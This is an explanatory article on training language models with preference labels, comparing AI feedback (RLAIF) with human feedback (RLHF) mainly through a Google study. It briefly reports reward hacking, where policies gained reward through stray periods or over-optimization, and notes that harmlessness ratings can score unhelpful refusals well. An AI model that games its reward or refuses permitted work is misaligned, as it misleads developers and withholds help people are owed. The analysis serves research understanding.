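# Can AI Feedback Replace Human Preference Labels at Scale?

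## How preference labels train a language model

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns in stages. The longest, pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text. Later stages turn it into an assistant, and one of them uses preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a judge picked as better. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judges are people, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the judge is another language model, known as the AI labeler.

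AI labels cost far less than human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) that AI labels also trained a model about as well on three tasks. It is still unknown whether this would hold with many more labels, on other tasks and for larger models. Training works in almost the same way with either kind of label, so this section starts with human labels.

### From imitation to reward

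A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to an executive order, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. To address this, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses, raising the probability of each token in the example given the tokens before it. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard, used on the order of 10,000 examples for this step. The SFT model is then the starting point for reinforcement learning, where the model being trained is called the policy.

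Training by imitation requires someone to write a good response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities like tone or safety, where no single response is correct. So developers sample two responses to the same prompt, often from the SFT model, and show both to an annotator.

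One pair in the survey comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgments. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source (answer A). Another answers "Jacob Zuma" (answer B). The annotator prefers A. The label records that preference, but not how strong it was or the reason for it.

Labels alone can't steer the training, because the policy will soon produce responses that no annotator has compared. A reward model fills the gap. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward *r*, for any prompt and response. The Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the labels:

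$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model currently gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 69%. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so a reward of 1.2 is neither good nor bad on its own.

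To fit the reward model, developers minimize the following loss, averaged over all the pairs in the dataset:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

For the South African pair, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator had chosen B, it would be −log 0.31, or 1.17, and the push on the gap would be more than twice as strong. Each training step moves the gap a little in the direction of the label. If the gap grows to 2, the predicted chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the reward model learns whatever features separate chosen responses from rejected ones, including features nobody meant to reward. If the labelers consistently favor long answers, the model will give long answers higher rewards.

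Bradley-Terry also assumes that all annotators share a single scale of quality. Liu and colleagues warn that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the rewards.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Next, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, so without some restraint, enough optimization tends to produce responses that score well for bad reasons, a failure known as reward hacking. Lee and colleagues may have seen a mild case. Both their RLHF and RLAIF policies often ended summaries with stray periods or spaces, which the researchers removed before showing the summaries to human evaluators.

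The usual restraint is a penalty on distance from the starting point. The full training objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response that the policy π writes, and π<sub>SFT</sub> is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence, D<sub>KL</sub>, is the average over the policy's own responses of log(π(y|x) / π<sub>SFT</sub>(y|x)). It is zero at the start of training, and it grows as the policy comes to favor responses that the SFT model would rarely have written.

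The constant β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given amount of drift from the SFT model. The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response by e<sup>r/β</sup> and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose the SFT model can only write A or B, and writes each half the time. With the reward gap of 0.8 and β = 1, the best policy writes A 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, it writes A 99.97% of the time. A small β turns a modest lead in reward into near certainty, even if the response with the higher reward isn't actually better. A real run takes a limited number of steps and may not reach the exact solution. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.05, in a version of the objective that also multiplies the reward by 1 − β.

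Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without the separate reward model. It runs the exact solution backwards. If every reward function has a best policy, then every policy implies a reward, namely β log(π(y|x) / π<sub>SFT</sub>(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out within a pair. Putting this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

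$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(A|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(B|x)}\right)$$

Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, but in its basic form the policy learns only from responses already in the dataset. Lambert notes that the loss can also fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. DPO works with both human and AI labels.

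### How an AI labeler makes a label

RLAIF uses an AI instead of people to label preferences, and the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the AI's probability that A beats B replaces the human one. Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in its 2022 work on Constitutional AI, where a list of written principles guided the labeler. Lee and colleagues used a simpler procedure, with general-purpose models from Google's PaLM 2 family as labelers.

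Their prompt opens with instructions. For summarization, these were either a short request to pick the better summary or a long guide to coherence, accuracy and coverage, much like the guides that human annotators get. A few worked examples may come next, followed by the source text, the two responses numbered 1 and 2, and a stub such as "Preferred Summary=" for the labeler to complete. For harmlessness, the prompt asked for the more harmful response, so the answer has to be flipped before training.

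The labeler can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The researchers first replace the stub with a request to explain which response is better. They then paste the labeler's explanation into the prompt and put the stub back, so the verdict depends on the explanation as well as the two responses.

At the end of the prompt, the labeling model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" without waiting for it to write a verdict. If these are 0.60 and 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens, rescaling the pair to sum to one gives 0.75 and 0.25.

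Those numbers depend partly on which response came first. A labeler has position bias when it tends to favor one position in the prompt regardless of which response is there. To measure this, Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often the labeler picked the same position both times. The largest PaLM 2 model did so on 18% of pairs, a smaller one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always picked the first position, while the two smaller ones nearly always picked the second.

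Their remedy is to run every pair in both orders and average. Here is a made-up case in which the labeler leans toward the first slot both times:

| Order in the prompt | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | For A | For B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B first, A second | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average | | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In each run, the response shown first wins. The average favors A because the labeler favored the first response more strongly when it was A. Averaging fully removes the position bias only if the bias is equally strong in both orders. It also can't create a preference where the labeler has none. If the labeler always gave 0.9 to the first response, whichever one it was, both responses would average 0.5.

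The researchers keep the result as a soft label, 0.6 to 0.4, and do not round it to a win for A. The reward model's loss on this pair becomes

$$L = -0.6 \log \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) - 0.4 \log \sigma\big(r(B) - r(A)\big)$$

which is lowest when σ of the gap equals 0.6, at a gap of about 0.41. A reward model with the earlier gap of 0.8 would therefore *narrow* it on seeing this label. A hard label for A would push the gap wider, with no point at which to stop. So the soft label passes on the labeler's doubt as well as its choice, which an ordinary human label, recording only the winner, does not. The doubt is the labeler's own, though. A 0.6 from the AI need not mean that 60% of people would prefer A.

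Lambert reports that AI labelers now more commonly write out their reasoning and then state a choice, whereas developers used to read preferences from the labelers' token probabilities. A stated choice is a hard label, unless developers sample several choices and use each response's share of the votes.

### Direct RLAIF

The reward model usually learns from responses generated by the starting policy. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those, and the reward model becomes outdated. Developers can periodically retrain it on new labels, but this is slow. Lee and colleagues propose an alternative, direct RLAIF, which removes the reward model and has the AI labeler score each response during reinforcement learning.

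There is no pair in this case, only a single response and a request to rate it from 1 to 10. For summaries, the prompt defines 1 as awful and 10 as perfect. The method reads the probability of each of the ten scores, rescales these to sum to one, and takes the weighted average:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \cdot P(i)$$

If the labeler assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, then s = 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. A last step rescales s to lie between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, so that 1 becomes −1 and 10 becomes 1, the reward for this response is about 0.36. The average is more useful than the most likely score, which might be 7 for many responses and would then give them all the same reward.

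Position bias can't arise in direct RLAIF because the labeler scores one response at a time. But the labeler has to apply its scale consistently across responses, which it doesn't have to do when choosing between two. It also has to score every response the policy generates during training, whereas in ordinary RLAIF it labels the dataset once. Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model for direct RLAIF to reduce the computation required.

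### What "as good as human labels" could mean

People who say that AI labels are as good as human ones may mean that the AI labels match human labels, that they train an equally good reward model, or that they train an equally good policy.

Matching is the easiest to check. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which the AI labeler and a human choose the same response. Lee and colleagues round soft labels to a winner before counting, so 0.6 to 0.4 counts the same as 0.99 to 0.01. To test a reward model, researchers keep some human-labeled pairs out of training and count how often the human's choice gets the higher reward. Testing the policy takes the most work because researchers have to finish the training and have evaluators compare the policies' responses. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer one policy's response to the other's.

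An AI labeler could disagree with people on many pairs and still train a decent reward model, provided its mistakes are random. The reward model fits many pairs at once, so random mistakes tend to cancel out. But if the mistakes lean in the same direction, the reward model learns that systematic bias. A high agreement rate doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are random or systematic.

Using the reward model to train a policy adds another difficulty, because optimization pushes the policy toward responses that were rare or missing among the labeled pairs. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee a good policy. Lower accuracy also doesn't always lead to a worse policy. In the Google study, reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on held-out human labels than those trained on human labels in all three tasks, yet the resulting policies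 did about as well or better.

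## The study that found AI and human labels equally good

Lee and colleagues at Google list "Can RLAIF replace RLHF?" as the first research question on their conference slides. Anthropic's 2022 work had left this question open because Anthropic trained its assistant on human and AI labels together and did not compare the two. The Google researchers trained separate policies on each kind of label and asked people which responses were better.

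### One pipeline, two sets of labels

The human labels came from public datasets. For summarization, the researchers used about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, which OpenAI had released with a human annotator's choice for each pair. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's conversations between a person and an assistant, each with two possible replies. Annotators picked the more informative and honest reply in the helpfulness data and the safer reply in the harmlessness data. Each dialogue task had more than 40,000 pairs.

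For the AI arm, PaLM 2 L relabeled the same pairs. This model had been instruction-tuned (fine-tuned with supervision on a wide range of tasks) but not trained with reinforcement learning. The much smaller PaLM 2 XS served as both the reward model and the policy. Before the summarization runs, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on Reddit summaries. For dialogue, they started from an instruction-tuned XS model instead.

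Lee and colleagues used the same number of pairs in both arms, so their comparison tests the quality of the labels. It gives little evidence about which kind of label would work better on a fixed budget. They estimate that an AI label costs less than a tenth as much as a human one, so a developer could buy many more AI labels for the same money.

The reinforcement learning algorithm was REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, with a baseline. The baseline comes from a separate value model that predicts the reward a response will receive. If it predicts 0.3 and the response receives 0.5, the update makes that response more likely, in proportion to the difference of 0.2. If the response receives only 0.1, the update makes it less likely, even though the reward was positive. Many developers used proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead, which also limits how much a single update can change the policy,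 but the researchers thought REINFORCE was simpler and still effective. Their summarization training used about a million sampled summaries.

The AI arm depended on human labels only for choosing the labeler's prompt. The researchers tried about ten prompts for each task and kept the one that agreed most often with human labels on a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. The best prompt for summaries combined the long guide to good summaries with written reasoning. For helpfulness, it was a short instruction plus written reasoning, and for harmlessness, a short instruction with two worked examples. Switching from the plainest prompt to the best one raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0% on summaries, from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpfulness and from 69.4% to 72.1% on harmlessness. A developer with no human labels would have had to guess which prompt to use.

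### What the evaluators preferred

Human evaluators saw a prompt with responses from several policies and ranked the responses from best to worst, without ties. Across all the experiments, three people ranked each of about 2,000 such sets of responses. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and found values between 0.6 and 0.7, depending on the session. With three raters, that corresponds to an average correlation of 0.40 to 0.55 between two people's rankings. So the evaluators agreed moderately well, but a good part of any one ranking reflected individual taste or noise.

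For harmlessness, evaluators marked each response separately as harmless or harmful instead of ranking the responses, because many were equally safe and so difficult to rank. The harmless rate is the share of responses they marked harmless.

| Task | Measure | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
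| Summaries | RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness | RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness | RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness | RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmlessness | Harmless rate, SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmlessness | Harmless rate, RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmlessness | Harmless rate, RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

The gaps between RLAIF and RLHF on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. When the two were compared head to head, the win rate did not differ significantly from 50% on either task. Evaluators preferred RLAIF's summaries to the ones that came with the Reddit posts 79% of the time, and RLHF's 80% of the time.

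The study adjusted for length because people may prefer a summary simply for covering more. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF summaries 161, compared with 132 for the SFT model. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that uses the ratio of two responses' lengths to predict which one an evaluator will choose, then took its prediction for responses of equal length.

For summaries, the correction removes more than half of each policy's lead over the SFT model. RLAIF drops from 21 points above an even split to 9, and RLHF from 23 to 11, so both still beat the SFT model by similar margins. The head-to-head figure falls from 50% to 47%, a surprisingly large drop for two policies whose average lengths differ by three characters. Lee and colleagues call the correction imperfect because it assumes that the regression captures how length affects preference. They would rather have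 trained all the policies to write at similar lengths.

On harmlessness, RLAIF beat RLHF by 12 points, a statistically significant difference, and by 13 after correcting for length. Evaluators judged only harm, though, so an unhelpful refusal could score as well as a careful, useful answer.

### Agreement, reward models and finished policies

The table sets the labeler's agreement rate beside the accuracy of the two reward models on human labels.

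| Task | AI labeler's agreement rate | Reward model from human labels | Reward model from AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpfulness | 69.1% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

Some of the gap between the reward models is expected, because one was trained on the same kind of human labels that the test uses. The gap also does not predict the policies' results in any obvious way. It is widest on helpfulness, at about 8 points, but the two policies tied there.

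Lee and colleagues compare the labeler's 78.0% on summaries with an earlier estimate that human annotators agree with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset. They conclude that the labeler performs well in absolute terms. The comparison probably makes the labeler look better than it is, because they measured the 78.0% only on pairs where the human annotator had reported high confidence, and those are likely to be easier.

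Smaller labelers agreed with people less often. On summaries, PaLM 2 S agreed 73.8% of the time and PaLM 2 XS 62.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Position bias, which was most common in the XS labeler, may explain part of the drop.

Elaborate prompting often made agreement worse. With eight worked examples, the large labeler's agreement on summaries fell to 69.8%. The researchers suspected their choice of example, so they ran ten trials, each with one example chosen at random. None did better than the same prompt with no example. They also had the labeler write 16 explanations for each pair and averaged the verdicts. At the most random setting, this cut agreement from 78.0% to 72.8%.

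To test whether small differences in agreement affect the finished policy, the researchers trained two summarization policies that differed only in the labeler's prompt. The agreement rate was 76.1% with the plain prompt and 78.0% with the detailed prompt and written reasoning. Evaluators preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction.

The reward models ranked in the opposite order. The one trained on labels from the plain prompt matched human choices 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on labels from the detailed prompt. A developer who chose the prompt with the more accurate reward model would therefore have ended up with the worse policy. Lee and colleagues say this comparison of just two policies is too limited to generalize from.

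### Smaller labelers and direct scores

The labeler in the main experiment was much larger than the policy, so RLAIF may have worked only because the labels came from a stronger model. To test this, the researchers repeated the summarization experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the labeler. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large model supplied the labels. The difference was not significant (p = 0.07), and after the length correction both figures were 59%.

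In this study, a loss of 15 points in agreement made little difference to the policy. That is hard to reconcile with the prompt experiment, where a gain of about 2 points went with a clear improvement. The two results aren't fully comparable, because evaluators in the prompt experiment also compared the two policies directly. Still, the agreement rate probably doesn't predict very well how good the policy will be.

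Lee and colleagues do not regard the same-size experiment as strict self-improvement. The labeler was an instruction-tuned XS model, while the policy started from an XS model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. The summaries the labeler compared also came from other models, which OpenAI had used to build the dataset.

They used the XS labeler again for direct RLAIF, and that policy beat the SFT model 74% of the time, the highest win rate over SFT in the main results. It also won 60% of the time against the same-size policy trained with a reward model. The length correction reduces these figures to 65% and 56%. Direct RLAIF may do better because the reward model loses some of the information in the labeler's judgments, and direct scoring avoids that loss.

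On helpfulness, direct RLAIF beat the SFT model 66% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary RLAIF, according to slides by Lee and colleagues. They also report in their published abstract that RLAIF can improve on the SFT model when the labeler and the initial policy are the exact same checkpoint (a copy of a model saved at some point in its training), which is closer to real self-improvement.

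Direct RLAIF looks at least as good as RLHF on these numbers, with a win rate of 74% on summaries compared with 73% for RLHF. But the reported comparisons do not include a head-to-head test between the two, or between same-size RLAIF and RLHF. Two policies can have similar win rates against the same weak opponent and still differ when people compare their responses side by side.

### Adding AI labels to human ones

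If AI labels are about as good as human ones, adding them to a human dataset might help. To test this, Lee and colleagues sampled new summaries from the RLHF and SFT policies, had PaLM 2 L label them, and trained a new reward model on the human and AI labels together.

Combining AI and human labels didn't help. The policy trained on both beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for RLHF alone, and evaluators preferred it to the RLHF policy 48% of the time. After the length correction, the win rates over SFT were 61% for the combined policy and 67% for RLHF, and the combined policy beat RLHF 46% of the time.

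The researchers think other ways of combining the labels could still work. They put both kinds into one training set and did not use the human labels to correct the AI ones. The human dataset may also have been large enough already for this task and this size of reward model, so extra labels of either kind would have added little. A comparison run with extra human labels could have tested that.

### What the researchers did not test

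The researchers varied the size of the labeler, but every policy they trained was a PaLM 2 XS model. They also trained every reward model on the full training set, so the results can't show whether AI and human labels improve a policy at the same rate as the number of labeled pairs grows.

Lee and colleagues report no repeat training runs either. Reinforcement learning involves many random choices, such as which responses the policy samples, and a number called the random seed fixes them. A run with a new seed gives a somewhat different policy. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports training runs on the same Reddit task with four seeds at each model size. Some of those runs ended in over-optimization, a form of reward hacking. Those runs used PPO and different models, so the Google runs may have been more or less stable. But with one run for each kind of label, an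 unlucky seed could make one kind look worse than it is, or hide a real difference.

Reward models also vary with the seed. To study this on the same summarization and helpfulness tasks, one can follow *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which took five pretrained models that differed only in their seed and fine-tuned each one five times, for 25 reward models per task. Even five runs per method may be too few. *SD-Search* (2026), which trains models to answer questions with a search engine, ran each method with five seeds and still called that "a modest sample" given how much reinforcement learning runs vary.

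The Google results give some idea of how large this noise might be. The recipe with the detailed prompt beat the SFT model 71% of the time in the main experiment and 67% in the prompt experiment. RLHF's raw win rate was 73% in the main experiment and 74% in the one on combined labels, but its length-corrected rate rose from 61% to 67%. The 4- and 6-point differences could come from different evaluators and prompts, or from different training runs, but both are larger than the 2-point gap between RLAIF and RLHF on summaries.

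For summarization, the two reward models also had different starting points. Giving each kind of label the starting point that suits it best can be sensible, but the experiment then compares two tuned training setups rather than the labels alone. A better starting point for the reward model trained on AI labels could have made up for worse labels.

A related problem is that the researchers relied partly on an AI evaluator to choose which training checkpoints people would rate. If that evaluator shares some of the AI labeler's preferences, it would pick the version of the RLHF policy that best fits those preferences, which isn't necessarily the version people would like best. This could have tilted the result toward RLAIF or made the two policies look more alike, though the effect is probably limited because people made the final comparisons.

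The researchers also used a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but left it out of their main results. After a length correction, neither RLHF nor RLAIF improved meaningfully on the SFT model there. Because neither method helped, this result provides almost no evidence about whether their labels are equally good. The omission also means that the headline result covers only three tasks, all of which were ones where preference training was already known to work.

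### Seventy summaries, and the meaning of "no significant difference"

Lee and colleagues read 70 examples to see how the RLAIF and RLHF summaries differed. Most were similar. Sometimes the RLHF policy made up a detail and the RLAIF policy did not. In one case, the post's author had written about a possible heart problem, and the RLHF summary added "I'm 20 years old", which the post neither stated nor implied. The RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences. The researchers called for "more systematic analysis" to establish whether these patterns hold at scale, not because they doubted the overall result.

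Seventy examples are too few to tell. Suppose people compared 70 pairs of summaries and split evenly. The 95% margin of error around that 50% would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{70}} \approx 0.117$$

or about 12 percentage points either way. The true preference could be anywhere from 38% to 62%. For made-up details it's worse, because only the pairs where exactly one summary has the fault can separate the policies. Say there were ten such pairs and the RLHF summary was at fault in seven. A fair coin lands heads at least seven times in ten about 17% of the time, so even that lopsided count would be weak evidence.

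The main comparisons were larger, but each had fewer than 2,000 rating instances because that total covers all of the experiments. The p-value of 0.07 for the same-size experiment allows a rough estimate. A gap between 71% and 68% would produce that p-value with about 1,500 ratings per policy, or 500 instances with three raters each, though the real figure could be quite different because the published win rates are rounded to whole numbers. If all 1,500 ratings were independent, the margin of error around a 50% win rate would be 2.5 points. But three people judging the same responses tend to agree, so their ratings provide less information than three separate comparisons. Counting only the 500 instances gives a margin of 4.4 points, so the true head-to-head rate on summaries could be anywhere from about 46% to 54%.

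So the data fit both an exact tie and a modest advantage for either kind of label. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, warns biologists that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against "no effect" but never for it. A small enough study will nearly always find no significant difference, however large the real one is. Halsey's remedies include confidence intervals and equivalence tests. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

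Later papers describe the Google result with different degrees of confidence. Liu and colleagues write that results "suggest" RLAIF can match RLHF on tasks such as summarization and dialogue, and warn that bias in the AI judge can still distort training. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes the study as "validating AI feedback as a substitute". The first description is reasonable, but validation would require a margin for how large a difference still counts as equivalent, and Lee and colleagues tested for a difference without setting one.

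The effect of the missing margin depends on how strict it would have been. Suppose evaluators had to choose RLAIF over RLHF at least 45% of the time. With the error of 4.4 points subtracted, the raw results would still pass, narrowly on summaries (50%) and more comfortably on helpfulness (52%). Both would fail if the requirement were 48%. The length-corrected result on summaries (47%) would fail either requirement. These calculations account for chance in which prompts and evaluators the researchers drew, but not for how the results might change if someone trained both policies again.

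## The case for replacing human labels entirely

Supporters of replacing human labels entirely consider the near-tie in the Google study good enough. They argue that if both kinds of label train about equally good policies, developers should buy the cheaper kind. Supporters add that AI labelers work faster and more consistently than people, and that developers can redirect them by rewriting a page of instructions. AI labelers also improve whenever language models do, while human annotators stay about the same.

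### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. At those prices, labeling their 92,000 pairs of summaries would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. The gap has probably grown since, because human labor costs stay roughly flat while the price of a given level of model performance keeps falling. In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course based on the textbook, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, and one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

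Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of AI labels in more detail in *Human or Synthetic?*. Their labeler, Qwen-3-32B, judged each pair 32 times with the order of the responses randomized, and they used the majority vote. Even with 32 votes, a helpfulness pair cost about one cent and a summary pair about two, including the cost of writing the prompt and both responses. A single vote on a helpfulness pair cost about three hundredths of a cent. They assumed a human-labeled pair cost $1.30, based on crowdworker costs in an earlier data collection.

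The researchers then compared human and AI labels at equal budgets, which the Google study did not do. For helpfulness, $1,000 pays for 769 human-labeled pairs or about 98,000 AI-labeled ones. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and then DPO. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, the AI-labeled data did at least as well as the human-labeled data. On helpfulness, the human-labeled data became competitive only at $13,000, and then beat the best AI-labeled result for two of the three models. On summaries, it never caught up. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best win rates against reference summaries were 59% with human labels and 72% with AI labels.

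These results are less favorable to AI *labels* than they look, because the two datasets contained different responses. The human-labeled summaries came from a 2020 dataset, whereas a much newer model wrote the AI-labeled ones. Since the SFT step imitates the chosen responses, the policy trained on AI-labeled data could win just by copying better writing. An AI evaluator also judged which policy won. The price difference is real, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the advantage came from the labels.

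Speed matters most when the labeler has to work during training, as in direct RLAIF. If people had to rate each of the million or so summaries in the Google runs at $0.67, the ratings would cost $670,000 and training would have to wait for them, so direct RLAIF is only practical with a model as the labeler.

### Why cheap labels can be worse labels

There is also a statistical argument for buying the cheap kind. Suppose a labeler flips a random share ε of its labels. On average, the flips shrink the difference between "A is better" and "B is better" by a factor of 1 − 2ε. For pairs that aren't lopsided to begin with, the number of labels needed to measure that difference equally well grows by roughly

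$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

A labeler that gets a quarter of its labels wrong needs four times as many labels as a perfect one. If its labels cost a hundredth as much as human ones, it could get 45% of them wrong and still match perfect human labels on the same budget.

This calculation assumes that extra prompts and responses cost almost nothing and that the errors are random. If the errors are systematic, buying more labels does not remove them.

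AI labelers seem to make fewer random errors than people. In Banerjee and colleagues' work, the labeler's 32 votes matched its own majority 91.9% of the time on helpfulness and 88.1% on summaries. Two people who independently judged 50 comparisons per task agreed with each other on 80% and 60%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first set measures a model's agreement with itself and the second measures agreement between two people on a different set of pairs. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes RLAIF's success to this kind of consistency. That may be part of the explanation, but a labeler can also be consistently wrong. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are the reverse.

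Supporters of replacement can accept that AI labelers are biased and argue that the bias is at least fixable. A developer who finds that the labeler overrates long answers can change its prompt and label the whole dataset again. Relabeling 100,000 pairs at a cent each would cost $1,000 and take much less time than retraining a few hundred annotators.

### From a constitution to rubrics

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, centers on a constitution, a list of principles that people write, covering questions such as whether an answer encourages violence. As Lambert describes it, the method uses the list twice. First, the model answers a prompt and revises its answer several times, each time to fit a principle drawn from the list, and developers fine-tune the model on the final revision. Second, an AI labeler receives a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and chooses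 the answer that fits the principles better.

Anthropic used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness but did not compare the two. Its follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), used only AI feedback to reduce problematic traits, but reported that adding human helpfulness data improved performance significantly. This counts against full replacement, at least with the AI labelers of 2023.

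Constitutional AI did give people a different job. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this as moving human oversight from labeling individual examples to setting general rules. One advantage of rules is that outsiders can read them and object to a particular one, which is hard to do with 100,000 labels.

A general principle can be too vague for a particular prompt, though. "Choose the more helpful answer" gives little guidance on a question about protein folding. Rubrics, which became popular in late 2024 and 2025, address this by listing criteria for each prompt. In an example from Lambert, a user asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric has hard rules, such as listing exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and softer principles, such as using language that stimulates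 curiosity.

In one recipe for science questions, a model writes 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and gives each a weight. Criteria for essential facts, important reasoning and optional extras have positive weights of up to 5, and common mistakes have weights of −1 or −2. An AI labeler then checks the response against the list. Here is a made-up rubric, scored by simple addition:

| Criterion | Weight | Response meets it? | Points |
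|---|---|---|---|
| Names the correct mechanism | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains why the alternative fails | 4 | No | 0 |
| Gives an example | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Mistake: confuses cause and effect | −2 | Yes | −2 |
| Total | | | 5 of a possible 11 |

The total becomes the reward, which is about 0.45 if the developer divides it by the maximum. The labeler answers several narrow questions rather than giving one overall score as in direct RLAIF, so a developer can see on which criterion the response lost points.

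Lambert reports that rubrics are already improving scientific reasoning and factuality. Rubrics can replace more human work than Constitutional AI did, because a model can write the criteria as well as apply them. People may then contribute only the instructions for writing rubrics. However, an improvement over the starting model doesn't show how human labels would have done on the same prompts, so these gains show that developers can train without human labels, but not that rubrics work as well.

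### How weak can a labeler be?

If AI labels keep improving with the models that make them, early results should understate what is possible now. According to Lambert, AI-generated training data only started to work with GPT-4-class models, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo weren't reliable enough to generate or supervise it. Yet two other groups found that a tiny model can label well enough. This is probably because they first trained their labelers on human preferences.

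*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) used a labeler with only 125 million parameters. Tao and Li split Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in two, trained the labeler on one part with its human labels, and had it label the other. They then trained policies ranging from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on the second part, once with the AI labels and once with the original human labels.

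The labeler agreed with people on just 60.6% of pairs, but a separate reward model scored policies trained on its labels about as high as those trained on human labels, or higher. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of policy on 100 prompts for each of five models, win rates were close to 50%. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the comparison could detect only a large difference. Labels from a prompted GPT-4 did no better than those from the tiny labeler.

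One of their checks is harder to interpret. They trained a policy only on pairs where the labeler had contradicted the human choice, and its average reward still rose by 1.79 over the untrained model, compared with 2.61 when they used all the pairs. Tao and Li conclude that many of the human labels were poor, and the reward model did score the labeler's choice higher in 44.3% of these disagreements. But training also included SFT on the chosen responses, and imitating either response in a pair probably helps a model that has never been trained on dialogue. If so, the experiment isn't very sensitive to label quality, and a tie is less impressive.

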